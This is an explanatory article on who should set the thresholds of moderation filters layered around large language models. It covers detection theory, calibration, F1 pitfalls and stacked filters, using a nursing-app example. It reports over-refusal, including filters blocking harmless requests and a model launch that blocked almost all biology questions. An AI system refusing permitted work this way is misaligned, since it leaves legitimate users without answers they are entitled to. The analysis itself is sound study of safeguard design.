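# Who should choose the thresholds of layered AI moderation filters

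## Moderation filters, thresholds and the parties who set them

A moderation filter is a classifier, usually smaller than the model it guards, that scores text or images for harmful content. When the score reaches a set value, called the threshold, the filter blocks the content, sends the request to a different model or flags it for human review. Companies put these filters around large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work.

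Many end users reach these models through applications that developers build on a provider's API. The provider, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, runs the model, and the API is the interface through which the application calls it. The provider and the developer can each filter both the request and the answer, so one exchange may pass through four filters, each with its own threshold, and it is not obvious who should set each one.

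### One request through the stack

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs a revision app for nursing students, and a student asks it how much paracetamol is fatal. This is an ordinary exam question in a pharmacology course, but the same words from a stranger in distress could indicate a risk of self-harm.

The developer's input filter runs first, before the request leaves the developer's system, and the developer sees whatever it returns. The developer can use a filter that someone else built. OpenAI, for example, offers a free moderation service that returns a yes-or-no flag and, for each category of harm, a score between 0 and 1. In its documentation, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". So one company can run a classifier while another decides how to act on its scores. If the student's question scores 0.41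 for self-harm and the developer blocks at 0.7, the filter lets the request through.

The provider's input filter runs next, on the provider's servers. Providers differ in what they tell the developer when it blocks a prompt. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, a blocked prompt produces an error, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an ordinary response marked as a refusal, usually with the name of a policy area such as "bio" or "cyber", but no score. The filter may also check more than what the student typed. Anthropic warns users that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a document can trigger one.

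The request then reaches the model itself, which may decline it. Refusal is a trained behaviour with no threshold to adjust, and its strength depends on the model. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) sent 720 prompts labelled harmful to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, with no filter around it. The model answered 527. One of the researchers checked 40 of those answers by hand and judged 34 harmful.

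The provider's output filter scores the model's answer, so it can give a harmless answer a low score even when the question was alarming. In the same experiment, the question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, enough to be blocked at a threshold of 0.5, while the model's answer scored 0.03. Output filters also make mistakes. A question about staging a massacre for a TV show scored only 0.41, but its answer scored 0.64 and the output filter blocked it. When an answer is streamed to the user, the filter can block it partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the incomplete answer.

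The developer's output filter runs last, and its result again goes to the developer. Streaming causes trouble here too, because OpenAI's service returns scores for a streamed answer only once the answer is complete. A developer who wants to check the answer before showing any of it has to hold the text back until then. The student sees either the answer or whatever notice the developer wrote.

Many applications have fewer stages than this, and a stage can fail without an obvious warning. If Azure's filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, and the developer finds out only by checking the response for an error message.

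### How a score becomes a decision

The rule is the same at every filter: act if the score is at or above the threshold. Many filters are themselves language models that output one word, "safe" or "unsafe". To get a score out of such a model, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, take its raw internal values for the two words, call them *u* for "unsafe" and *s* for "safe", and compute

p(unsafe) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ).

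If *u* is larger than *s* by 1, the score is about 0.73. A threshold of 0.5 blocks that item and a threshold of 0.8 lets it through. A lower threshold therefore makes the filter stricter, which is easy to get backwards. In its overview of guardrails, Microsoft labels the setting that flags everything from low severity upwards "least restrictive" and the one that flags only the worst content "most restrictive", the reverse of what its own descriptions imply.

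A filter's score may measure the severity of harm rather than its likelihood. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* distinguishes the probability that content belongs to a harm category from its severity if it does. Friendly insults can rate high on probability and low on severity. Ding and colleagues trained their own filter to score severity from 0 to 100, and suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. A threshold of 0.5 on one filter therefore has no fixed relation to 0.5 on another.

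Some filters give their owners almost no useful choice of threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a filter that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8 percent of its scores were zero or one. When limited to false alarms on one percent of harmless traffic, the filter kept only about a tenth of its ability to detect harm.

Now the errors. Suppose 10,000 requests reach one filter and 100 of them are harmful. The figures below are illustrative.

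| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through (misses) | Harmless, blocked (false alarms) | Harmless, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 99 | 9,801 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 198 | 9,702 |
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 495 | 9,405 |

A miss is harmful content that the filter lets through, and a false alarm is harmless content that it acts on. The detection rate, which medical writers call sensitivity and machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches 90 percent of harmful requests and acts on 198 of 9,900 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. The filter's operating point is its two error rates together, here 10 percent misses and 2 percent false alarms.

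The base rate, meaning the share of all traffic that is harmful, is 1 percent here, and it strongly affects how much of what the filter blocks is harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks 288 requests. More than two thirds of them are harmless, even though it blocks only one harmless request in fifty, because harmless requests are so much more common. In an application where one request in a thousand is harmful, the same filter at the same threshold would block about 9 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones.

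The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a filter's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The table gives three points on the curve: 80 percent detection at 1 percent false alarms, 90 at 2, and 95 at 5. Doctors use the same plot for diagnostic tests. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains that a test that carries no information gives a straight diagonal line, while the curve of a more accurate test runs closer to the top left corner. Changing the threshold only moves the filter to another point on the same curve, so getting a better curve requires a better filter.

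The curve alone does not determine which threshold to use. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches ten more harmful requests and blocks 99 more harmless ones. Lowering it again to 0.3 catches five more harmful requests and blocks another 297 harmless ones. Whether either step is worth taking depends on how many times worse one miss is than one false alarm. A formula can calculate the best threshold from that ratio and the base rate.

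In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's tests, an input filter at 0.5 reduced the number of harmful prompts the small model answered from 527 of 720 to 17, but increased the number of harmless prompts the system turned away from 3 of 250 to 27. They also tried a tiered arrangement that blocked prompts scoring 0.9 or more, passed those below 0.3 and checked the answers to everything in between. It let through more harmful prompts, 40, but turned away fewer harmless ones, 10. These rates should not be applied to ordinary traffic, because the harmless prompts came from a benchmark for excessive refusal and nearly three quarters of the whole set was harmful.

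Researchers and developers often leave the threshold at the conventional 0.5 instead of choosing one. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages, tried other values on two fine-tuned filters, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B. Their F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of blocks that are correct, peaked at thresholds near 0.1, so 0.5 was a poor choice for these two filters.

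### Five choices, possibly five owners

Choosing the threshold is one of several decisions about a filter that different people can make, but arguments about who controls the filter tend to conflate them.

Another is coverage, meaning which kinds of content the filter is for. Ding and colleagues found that changing the threshold could not fully adapt a filter trained on one definition of harm to another, so a developer whose filter is too broad may not be able to fix it just by raising the threshold. They labelled the same content under three levels of strictness and picked a new threshold for each existing open-source filter at each level. The F1 score of one leading filter, Qwen3Guard, still dropped by 19.2 percent between its best level and its worst on user prompts. Anthropic changed the coverage when it wanted fewer false alarms from the biology filter on its Claude Fable 5 model. According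 to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules that define the covered content and retrained the classifier, and the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent in its tests.

Another choice is what happens when the filter flags a request. The system might refuse, attach a warning for the developer, delay the answer for a further check, or hand the request to a less capable model, which is known as a fallback. The same flag can lead to different outcomes for different people. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic's own apps automatically passed a flagged Fable 5 prompt to an older model, while the API refused it unless the caller had turned on the fallback. A false alarm does much less harm when the user gets a somewhat weaker answer instead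 of no answer, so a fallback justifies a stricter threshold.

Providers have separate rules for turning filters off. Google lets developers disable some of its filters but keeps others permanently on, and Microsoft lets only approved customers turn filters off.

Finally, not everyone can see the filter's scores. Google has two settings that block nothing, but only one returns the filter's ratings to the developer. Without scores, a developer can count refusals but cannot tell a request that barely crossed the threshold from one far beyond it. Even developers who see the scores may not know the threshold. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant asks the company to publish the cut-off behind its yes-or-no flag because developers currently have to guess it.

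In the nursing app, these decisions could be divided among three parties. The provider decides that its filter covers self-harm and that nobody may turn it off. The developer picks one of the provider's three strictness levels and arranges for a flagged question to bring up a helpline number beside a textbook answer from a fallback model. The nursing college that pays for the app runs it in its own cloud account and forbids the loosest level. The college's rule is realistic, since Microsoft lets administrators impose minimum controls on every model deployment in a subscription. No single party controls the self-harm filter. The developer sets the threshold within limits, but can't see how close the students' questions come to it because only the provider sees numerical scores.

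### Who knows what, and who pays

Authors use different names for the parties. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls the company that trains a model the "developer" and the one that serves it to users the "deployer" or "integrator". Calling the company that runs the model the "provider" and the one that builds on it the "developer" makes the difference in what they know fairly plain.

A provider sees traffic from many applications. It can notice the same trick in several of them, and it collects enough harmful requests to estimate how many its filter misses. It also knows what its model can do. But it may not know that a stream of overdose questions comes from nursing students.

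OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks developers to consider their customer base and the range of inputs those customers will send, which developers are well placed to know. But a small developer sees too little harmful traffic to estimate a filter's miss rate. If one request in a thousand is harmful, an app that handles 2,000 requests a month will receive about two harmful ones.

Filter errors mostly harm people other than those who set the thresholds. False alarms affect end users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. That may well have been the right decision, but the users who lost their answers did not make it. Users can also lose access because of other people's requests. OpenAI warns that an organisation whose traffic repeatedly reaches its high-risk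 thresholds can lose access to the model, which would take the application away from everyone who uses it.

Misses often harm third parties, who may never have used the application. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found both kinds of error concentrated on particular groups. All five services let through too much hate speech that relied on insinuation rather than slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also acted too often against replies to hate speech, reclaimed slurs, and content that was merely about Black, Jewish, Muslim or LGBTQIA+ people. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give developers better guidance on setting thresholds, and so assume that developers should set them.

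The provider sees a wider range of harm, while the developer better understands what a request means in its setting. The people who are affected by many of the filters' mistakes control neither threshold. Because both companies may be filtering the same request, the right threshold for one depends on the threshold the other has chosen.

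## How to set the threshold of one filter

In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 blocked 9.9 more harmless requests for every extra harmful one it caught. That is worthwhile if a miss is more than 9.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it again, to 0.3, is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 59.4 times as bad. A developer who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should stop at 0.5, and one who considers it 100 times as bad should go on to 0.3. The general rule applies the same arithmetic to every possible score.

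### The cheaper action at each score

Let π be the base rate, and let *p*₁(*x*) and *p*₀(*x*) be how often the filter gives the score *x* to harmful and to harmless requests. Nowak (2011), in *Introduction to Detection Theory*, derives the rule by taking one score at a time. If the filter lets through everything that scores *x*, the expected cost is π × *p*₁(*x*) × the cost of a miss. If it blocks everything that scores *x*, the expected cost is (1 − π) × *p*₀(*x*) × the cost of a false alarm. The decision at one score has no effect on the costs at any other, so the cheapest policy takes the cheaper action at each. The filter should act when

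*p*₁(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*) ≥ ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the score is for a harmful request than for a harmless one. The right side is the fixed value this ratio must reach before the filter should block. With a base rate of 1 percent, (1 − π) / π is 99, so if missing a harmful request were as bad as blocking a harmless one, the ratio would have to be at least 99. If a miss is 50 times worse, the required ratio falls to about 2. If harm is ten times rarer and each miss ten times worse, the threshold hardly moves because the two changes offset each other.

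The harm of a miss or a false alarm is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one, as Landy makes explicit in *Signal Detection Theory*. For a false alarm, this is how much worse it is to block a harmless request than to answer it. A fallback reduces that difference and so lowers the threshold for blocking.

The rule also picks out a point on the ROC curve. Lowering the threshold slightly past a score *t* raises the detection rate in proportion to *p*₁(*t*) and the false-alarm rate in proportion to *p*₀(*t*), so the slope of the curve at that point is the likelihood ratio. If *D* is the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the average cost per request is

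π × (cost of a miss) × (1 − *D*) + (1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm) × *F*.

Operating points with equal loss lie on a straight line whose slope is the right side of the rule. The best operating point is where the curve touches the line with the lowest loss it can reach, and the curve and the line have the same slope there. Between the thresholds 0.8 and 0.5 in the earlier example, detection rises by 10 points while false alarms rise by 1 point, so the curve has a slope of 10. Dividing 99 by 10 gives the break-even ratio of 9.9.

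The theory comes from radio engineering. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, imagined an observer who watches a voltage for a fixed time and has to decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They asked what method the observer should use and what receiver would carry it out. This receiver is the R in "ROC curve". Green and Swets brought the theory into psychology with a 1966 textbook that treated a human listener as the receiver. Experimenters could then measure separately how well a person tells signal from noise and how readily that person answers "yes". The quality of a moderation filter's classifier can likewise be separated from the choice of threshold.

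A single threshold is the best policy only if the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score. Landy shows that when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's, the ratio can be high at both ends of the scale. A filter that gave encoded attacks unusually low scores would have this problem, which changing the threshold would not fix.

### One filter, three developers

Suppose a filter's scores on harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores on harmful requests follow the same curve centred on 3. One request in a hundred is harmful. These numbers are illustrative, and the scores run beyond 1 because they stand for a filter's raw values before conversion to a 0–1 scale. For curves of this shape, Landy gives the best threshold as

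*t* = *d*/2 + ln(β)/*d*,

where *d* is the distance between the two means and β is the right side of the rule. Here *d* is 3 and β is 99 divided by the cost ratio *k*, so *t* = 1.5 + ln(99/*k*)/3.

Three developers use this filter. The developer of a fiction-writing tool, who loses customers whenever the filter blocks a murder scene, puts the cost ratio at 5. The developer of the nursing app puts it at 50, and the developer of a chatbot for teenagers puts it at 500. The best threshold for the fiction tool is 2.50, at which the filter catches 69 of every 100 harmful requests and blocks 62 of every 9,900 harmless ones. For the nursing app it is 1.73, at which the filter catches 90 and blocks 416. For the teenagers' chatbot it is 0.96, at which the filter catches 98 and blocks 1,668.

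The table shows what the errors cost per 10,000 requests, counting one false alarm as one unit and using the unrounded thresholds.

| Application (cost ratio) | Threshold 2.50 | Threshold 1.73 | Threshold 0.96 | No filter | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction tool (5) | **216** | 467 | 1,678 | 500 | 9,900 |
| Nursing app (50) | 1,597 | **924** | 1,771 | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Teenagers' chatbot (500) | 15,405 | 5,498 | **2,702** | 50,000 | 9,900 |

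If the provider sets a threshold of 1.73 for everyone, the loss from errors on the nursing app doesn't change. On the fiction tool it is 467 units instead of 216, which is barely better than having no filter, and on the teenagers' chatbot it is 5,498 instead of 2,702. A common threshold of 2.50 would be so loose for the chatbot that refusing every request would result in a smaller loss.

The provider could instead choose the threshold that minimises total harm across the three applications. If they have equal traffic and a false alarm is equally harmful in each, that threshold is 1.29. Total harm is then about 5,350 units, 39 percent more than the 3,842 units with three separate thresholds. The chatbot's misses are so harmful that they weigh most heavily in the total. The fiction tool's share is about 995 units, twice the harm of running no filter, so its developer would still be better off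 switching the filter off.

Whoever sets the threshold doesn't need to know the cost ratio exactly. If the true ratio for the nursing app is 100 and its developer sets the threshold for 50, the filter's errors cost about 8 percent more than they would at the best threshold. Misjudging the ratio by a factor of ten roughly doubles the cost, as the table shows for the other two applications. A developer who knows only that the ratio is in the dozens rather than the hundreds can therefore get most of the rule's benefit.

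Setting the threshold by feel is riskier. Landy reports that when one answer is much more often right or much more valuable, people in perception experiments usually shift their criterion in the correct direction but not far enough. The experiments did not involve moderation filters, so this evidence is only suggestive, but moderation has a similar imbalance because harmful requests are usually rare.

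### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule becomes simpler if the filter's score is the true probability that a request is harmful. The filter should then act when the score is at least

1 / (1 + *k*),

which is about 0.17 for the fiction tool, 0.02 for the nursing app and 0.002 for the teenagers' chatbot. The base rate no longer appears because the probability already includes it. The conventional threshold of 0.5 is right only when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which few developers would say of their own application.

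Doctors already use thresholds of this kind. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, compare two thresholds for following up a mammogram, a 5 percent and a 2 percent probability of cancer. In their illustration, the lower threshold finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms another 30 of every 100 women without cancer. By the formula, 5 percent is right if missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and 2 percent is right if it is 49 times as bad.

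Few moderation filters give true probabilities. A filter is calibrated if its scores match the actual rates of harm, so that about 20 percent of the items it scores at 0.2 are harmful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested the calibration of six general-purpose open models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven public safety datasets. All six models were overconfident. Hu corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one number fitted to each model. That number ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

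A temperature of 9 drastically lowers a score of 0.99, to 0.62, on a test set where half the items are harmful. In traffic where 1 percent of requests are harmful, the same raw score of 0.99 would correspond to a probability of about 1.7 percent, which is below the nursing app's cut-off. This calculation assumes that the filter has the same error rates on the traffic as on the test set, but it shows why a developer can't take a threshold directly from a vendor's scale.

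Temperature scaling keeps the items in the same order, so it doesn't change the ROC curve. It also can't separate items that the filter scored the same, so it would not fix the reasoning filter whose scores were nearly all zero or one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, which examined that filter, also introduces ResponseGuard, a filter that classifies in one pass without writing out any reasoning. ResponseGuard's confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average, and by 1.5 after temperature scaling. When the half of cases with the lowest confidence were passed to someone else, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2 to 5.5 percent. The comparison covers only one reasoning filter, so it doesn't show that reasoning filters in general perform poorly.

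### When nobody can state the costs

The rule requires measuring both errors in the same unit, which is sometimes possible in medicine. In an appendix on screening, the US National Academies suppose that detecting a cancer early gains half a year of life and that a false positive loses 0.05 years, so a missed cancer counts ten times as much as a false positive. Moderation has no comparable unit for weighing a leaked toxin recipe against an annoyed pharmacology student, and people who set its thresholds often turn to criteria that seem to avoid the comparison.

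One such criterion is a cap on false alarms. For example, the filter may act on at most 1 percent of harmless requests, and within that limit it should catch as many harmful ones as possible. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that a threshold on the likelihood ratio is the best way to do this too. In the running example, a 1 percent cap puts the threshold at 2.33, where the filter catches 75 of every 100 harmful requests. The cap also implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody made that judgement deliberately. A threshold of 2.33 is right if a miss is about 8 times as bad. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, the same cap would imply that a miss is about 84 times as bad.

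A cap is practical because setting it takes only harmless examples, and even a small developer has many of those. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for doing this called conformal calibration. For each new item, the method counts how many items in a sample of confirmed harmless ones scored at least as high, adds one, and divides by the sample size plus one. The filter acts if the result is at or below the cap. With 2,000 harmless items and a cap of 1 percent, it acts if 19 or fewer of them scored at least as high as the new item.

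Bista and colleagues compared conformal calibration with an ordinary threshold tuned on a separate validation set, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They used three classifiers: a small model trained for the task, and two older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they prompted for a probability. The data came from public collections of email, where the harmful class was phishing and spam, so their numbers may not carry over to chatbot requests.

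| Classifier | Distinct scores | False alarms, ordinary threshold | Detection, ordinary threshold | False alarms, conformal | Detection, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained BERT model | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

With the ordinary threshold, Claude's false alarms reached four times the target. Conformal calibration kept all three classifiers under the cap but reduced GPT-4o's detection by a third. GPT-4o used only ten different scores, which left very few places to put a threshold, and the nearest one that satisfied the cap was far too lenient. Temperature scaling didn't help either general-purpose model because it left the same few scores in the same order.

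Averaging three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness gave 105 distinct scores and raised detection to 73.2 percent, with false alarms at 0.5 percent. Averaging would probably do little for the reasoning filter with scores stuck at zero and one, because its verdict changed in only 2.5 percent of cases when testers made it reason again about the same text.

Conformal calibration guarantees the cap on false alarms only if new harmless traffic resembles the sample. When Bista and colleagues calibrated the BERT model on harmless email from one source and tested it on another, false alarms reached 2.1 percent, twice the cap. They recommend using at least 1,000 harmless examples and recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt. The method also does not limit misses, so a developer can meet the cap with a filter that catches very little.

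A second criterion is how many flagged requests reviewers can check. Some bowel-cancer screening programmes also take this kind of capacity into account. If reviewers can read 200 flagged requests out of every 10,000, the threshold in the running example has to be about 2.25, and 77 of the flagged requests will be harmful. Bista and colleagues give the example of a company that receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 1 percent are phishing. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent sends about 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts, and a rate of 1.5 percent sends about 750. A capacity limit has the weakness of tying the threshold to staffing. If traffic doubles but the team stays the same size, the threshold has to rise even though the requests are no safer.

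Youden's index is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Software packages commonly offer it as a way to find the "optimal" cut-off, and NCSS's *One ROC Curve and Cutoff Analysis*, a manual for one such package, lists it among the usual measures. The index gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms, so it is highest where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. By the cost-weighted rule, that point is best only if the cost ratio equals (1 − π) / π. Choosing a threshold by Youden's index therefore amounts to claiming that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm when the base rate is 1 percent, and 999 times as bad when it is one in a thousand.

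In the running example, the index gives a threshold of 1.5. At that threshold, errors on the fiction tool would cost 695 units, again worse than no filter. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) used Youden's index to choose what they call the optimal threshold for three classifiers of toxic text, without mentioning costs or a base rate in use. They measured how much of the harmful region inside each classifier they could mathematically certify as caught. For one classifier, they could certify 55 percent at Youden's threshold and 100 percent at a threshold low enough to catch every harmful item in their evaluation set.

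Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin proposed in 2006 for medical prediction models, is more candid about costs. It counts the harmful items caught and subtracts the false alarms at an exchange rate of one over the cost ratio:

net benefit = (harmful items caught / all items) − (false alarms / all items) × (1/*k*).

An analyst calculates it over a range of cost ratios and compares the filter with the two simplest policies, acting on nothing and acting on everything. At a threshold of 1.73, the filter in the running example does better than both policies for any cost ratio between about 5 and 930. People who cannot agree on a ratio might well agree that it lies in that range. That would be enough to justify having the filter, but not to justify a threshold of 1.73, since both the fiction tool and the teenagers' chatbot would do much better at other thresholds.

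### Why one F1 figure does not settle a threshold

Developers who compare filters will mostly find F1 scores. With *TP* for harmful items caught, *FP* for false alarms and *FN* for misses,

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

F1 counts a miss and a false alarm equally in its denominator, so it can't account for one being worse than the other. Thresholds with very different results can also have the same F1. In the running example, thresholds of 2.50 and 3.06 both score 0.60, but the first catches 69 harmful requests with 62 false alarms, and the second catches 48 with 11 false alarms.

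The result also depends on how much of the test set is harmful. A filter that catches 90 percent of harmful requests with 2 percent false alarms has an F1 of 0.94 on an evenly split test set and 0.46 on traffic where 1 percent is harmful. In the running example, the threshold with the highest F1 is about 1.46 on a balanced test set and about 2.78 on real traffic. On real traffic, the lower threshold would block about 720 harmless requests to catch 94 harmful ones. Even the higher threshold suits only a developer who considers a miss about twice as bad as a false alarm.

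Published comparisons show the same problem. *PGuard* (2026) reports average F1 scores between 0.822 and 0.836 on text requests for six versions of a filter from Alibaba. A buyer who looked only at F1 would miss that one version blocked 6.1 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful, while the other five blocked between 13.6 and 15.4 percent.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, tested a range of filters on 7,232 prompts from three datasets. Its headline figure is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores. One dataset has 5,083 real chatbot prompts, about 7 percent of them toxic, and another has 450 hand-written prompts, 44 percent of them unsafe. The average therefore mixes very different base rates, and each hand-written prompt counts as much as about eleven real ones. Artificial Analysis acknowledges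 that F1 doesn't show where the errors come from, and charts detection and false alarms separately. It suggests permissive filters for creative tools and consumer chat, and restrictive ones for clinical tools and child safety. These suggestions reflect, without numbers, how harmful a missed detection is relative to a false alarm in each use.

Hu also uses the cost formula to compare whole filters. In the Safety-Flag tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10 percent of them but missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. Qwen2.5-32B scored best on the formula over most combinations of base rate and cost ratio. OLMo-2-7B, one of the least accurate models overall, scored best when harmful content was rare, and Gemma-2-9B did so only when harmful content was common and misses were weighted heavily.

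Hu's error rates, combined with the three developers' costs, give the total cost of each model's errors. At a base rate of 1 percent and a cost ratio of 5, errors by OLMo-2-7B would cost about 1,240 units per 10,000 requests and errors by Qwen2.5-32B about 1,885. At a ratio of 50, OLMo-2-7B's errors would cost more, at 3,675 units compared with 2,276 for Qwen2.5-32B. With no filter, the fiction tool's cost would be only 500, so at these error rates its developer would do better to use neither model. Both models would do better on real traffic than these figures suggest, because several of the datasets contain harmless items chosen to look harmful.

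A more basic limit of Hu's comparison is that each model gave only a yes-or-no verdict, so the study compares one operating point per model, not whole ROC curves. A different threshold might make OLMo-2-7B catch much more. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", two of the four models tested switched between mostly over-flagging and mostly under-flagging on some datasets. A developer who uses a general-purpose model as a filter should therefore check the threshold again after any edit to the prompt.

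### Who can supply the three inputs

The rule needs the filter's error curve, the base rate and the costs. The developer can and should measure the false-alarm half of the error curve, using the application's own harmless traffic. If nursing students' questions about overdoses raised harmless scores by half a unit in the running example, false alarms at a threshold of 1.73 would rise from 416 to about 1,090 per 10,000. An average over the provider's other customers would hide this increase.

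Estimating a miss rate of 10 percent to within 3 points takes about 385 harmful requests. The small app that receives two a month would need 16 years to collect them, so the provider has to supply the miss rates for the curve.

Either company can estimate the base rate from a count of flags, if it knows the filter's error rates. The estimate is

π = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

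The filter in the earlier example flagged 2.88 percent of requests. With 90 percent detection and 2 percent false alarms, that gives the correct base rate of 1 percent. When harm is rare, this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate in this application were 2.5 percent, the same flag rate would mean a base rate of about 0.4 percent. The provider has the flags from its own filter but needs the developer to identify which ones were mistakes.

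Traffic data cannot show how much harm a miss or a false alarm does. The developer knows best what a false alarm does to users, and the provider may know better what a determined attacker could do with the model's answer. Neither bears most of the harm that a miss does to outsiders. The developer of the fiction tool may have arrived at a ratio of 5 by counting only the misses that would embarrass the company. If the harm to everyone is ten times that, the ratio should be 50 and the threshold 1.73, but the application's own records would not reveal the error.

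## How the best threshold changes when filters are stacked

The threshold of 1.73 for the nursing app is based on the assumption that nothing else filters the traffic. If the provider and the developer each run a filter and both make this assumption, each will correctly calculate 1.73, but together their filters will block more than three times as many harmless requests as they would with the best pair of thresholds.

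### How two verdicts combine

Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the two filters' miss rates, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ their false-alarm rates. Suppose the filters' errors are independent, so that one filter's score doesn't help predict the other's among harmful requests or among harmless ones.

| Rule | Combined miss rate | Combined false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Block if any filter flags | *m*₁ × *m*₂ | 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) |
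| Confirm: block only if both flag | 1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) | *f*₁ × *f*₂ |

Under the block-if-any rule, a request has to get past both filters, so the miss rates for harmful requests multiply, while the false alarms on harmless ones add up, apart from a small overlap. Under the confirm rule, which blocks a request only when both filters flag it, the false alarm rates multiply and the misses add up, apart from the overlap.

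If two companies each refuse whatever their own filter flags, they are using the block-if-any rule, whether or not anyone chose it. The confirm rule requires the companies to agree, because each has to let through some requests that its own filter flagged.

### Two filters on the nursing app

Suppose both filters have the same score curves as the running example, 1 percent of requests are harmful, and the cost ratio is 50. The table gives the errors per 10,000 requests under the block-if-any rule.

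| Arrangement | Provider's threshold | Developer's threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 1.73 | none | 10.2 | 416 | 924 |
| Each party ignores the other | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.0 | 815 | 866 |
| Developer adjusts to the provider | 1.73 | 2.48 | 3.0 | 479 | 632 |
| Both thresholds chosen together | 2.23 | 2.23 | 4.8 | 255 | 497 |

A second filter with a threshold of 1.73 removes nine of the ten remaining misses but nearly doubles the false alarms, so the cost falls by only 6 percent. The developer does much better by choosing a threshold that accounts for the provider's filter. That filter lets through about 10 of the 100 harmful requests and 9,484 of the 9,900 harmless ones. This lowers the base rate of harmful requests from 1 percent to 0.11 percent, and the best threshold is higher when harmful requests are rarer.

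The one-filter rule needs only one extra factor. If the other filter has a miss rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the developer should block when

*p*₁(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*) ≥ ((1 − π) / π) × (1/*k*) × (1 − *f*) / *m*.

When the provider's threshold is 1.73, the new factor is 0.958 / 0.102, or about 9.4. It raises the required likelihood ratio from 2 to 18.7 and the developer's best threshold from 1.73 to 2.48. The order of the filters doesn't change this result. A developer's input filter usually runs before the provider's, on traffic where 1 percent is still harmful, but its decisions matter only for requests that the provider's filter would let through.

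When the parties choose together, each relaxes its threshold to 2.23. Someone auditing either filter alone would think it was badly set, because it misses 22 percent of harmful requests and would cost about 1,230 by itself. Together, the two filters cost little more than half as much as one well-set filter.

Two filters can cost more than one if each threshold is set as though the other filter didn't exist. For the teenagers' chatbot, which has a cost ratio of 500, one filter at 0.96 costs 2,702. Two filters at 0.96 cost about 3,080, because they block 31 percent of harmless requests to prevent two more misses. Raising both thresholds to 1.71 would lower the cost to about 1,330. The problem grows with the number of filters. If all four filters that one exchange can pass through were independent and set at 1.73, the nursing app's cost would be about 1,560, compared with 924 for a single filter.

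A developer can compensate for a provider threshold that is too loose much more easily than for one that is too strict. If the provider sets its threshold at 2.50, the nursing app's developer can set its own at 2.12 and bring the cost to about 520, close to the lowest possible. If the provider chooses 0.96, the lowest cost the developer can reach is about 1,730, because the developer's filter can't restore requests the provider has blocked.

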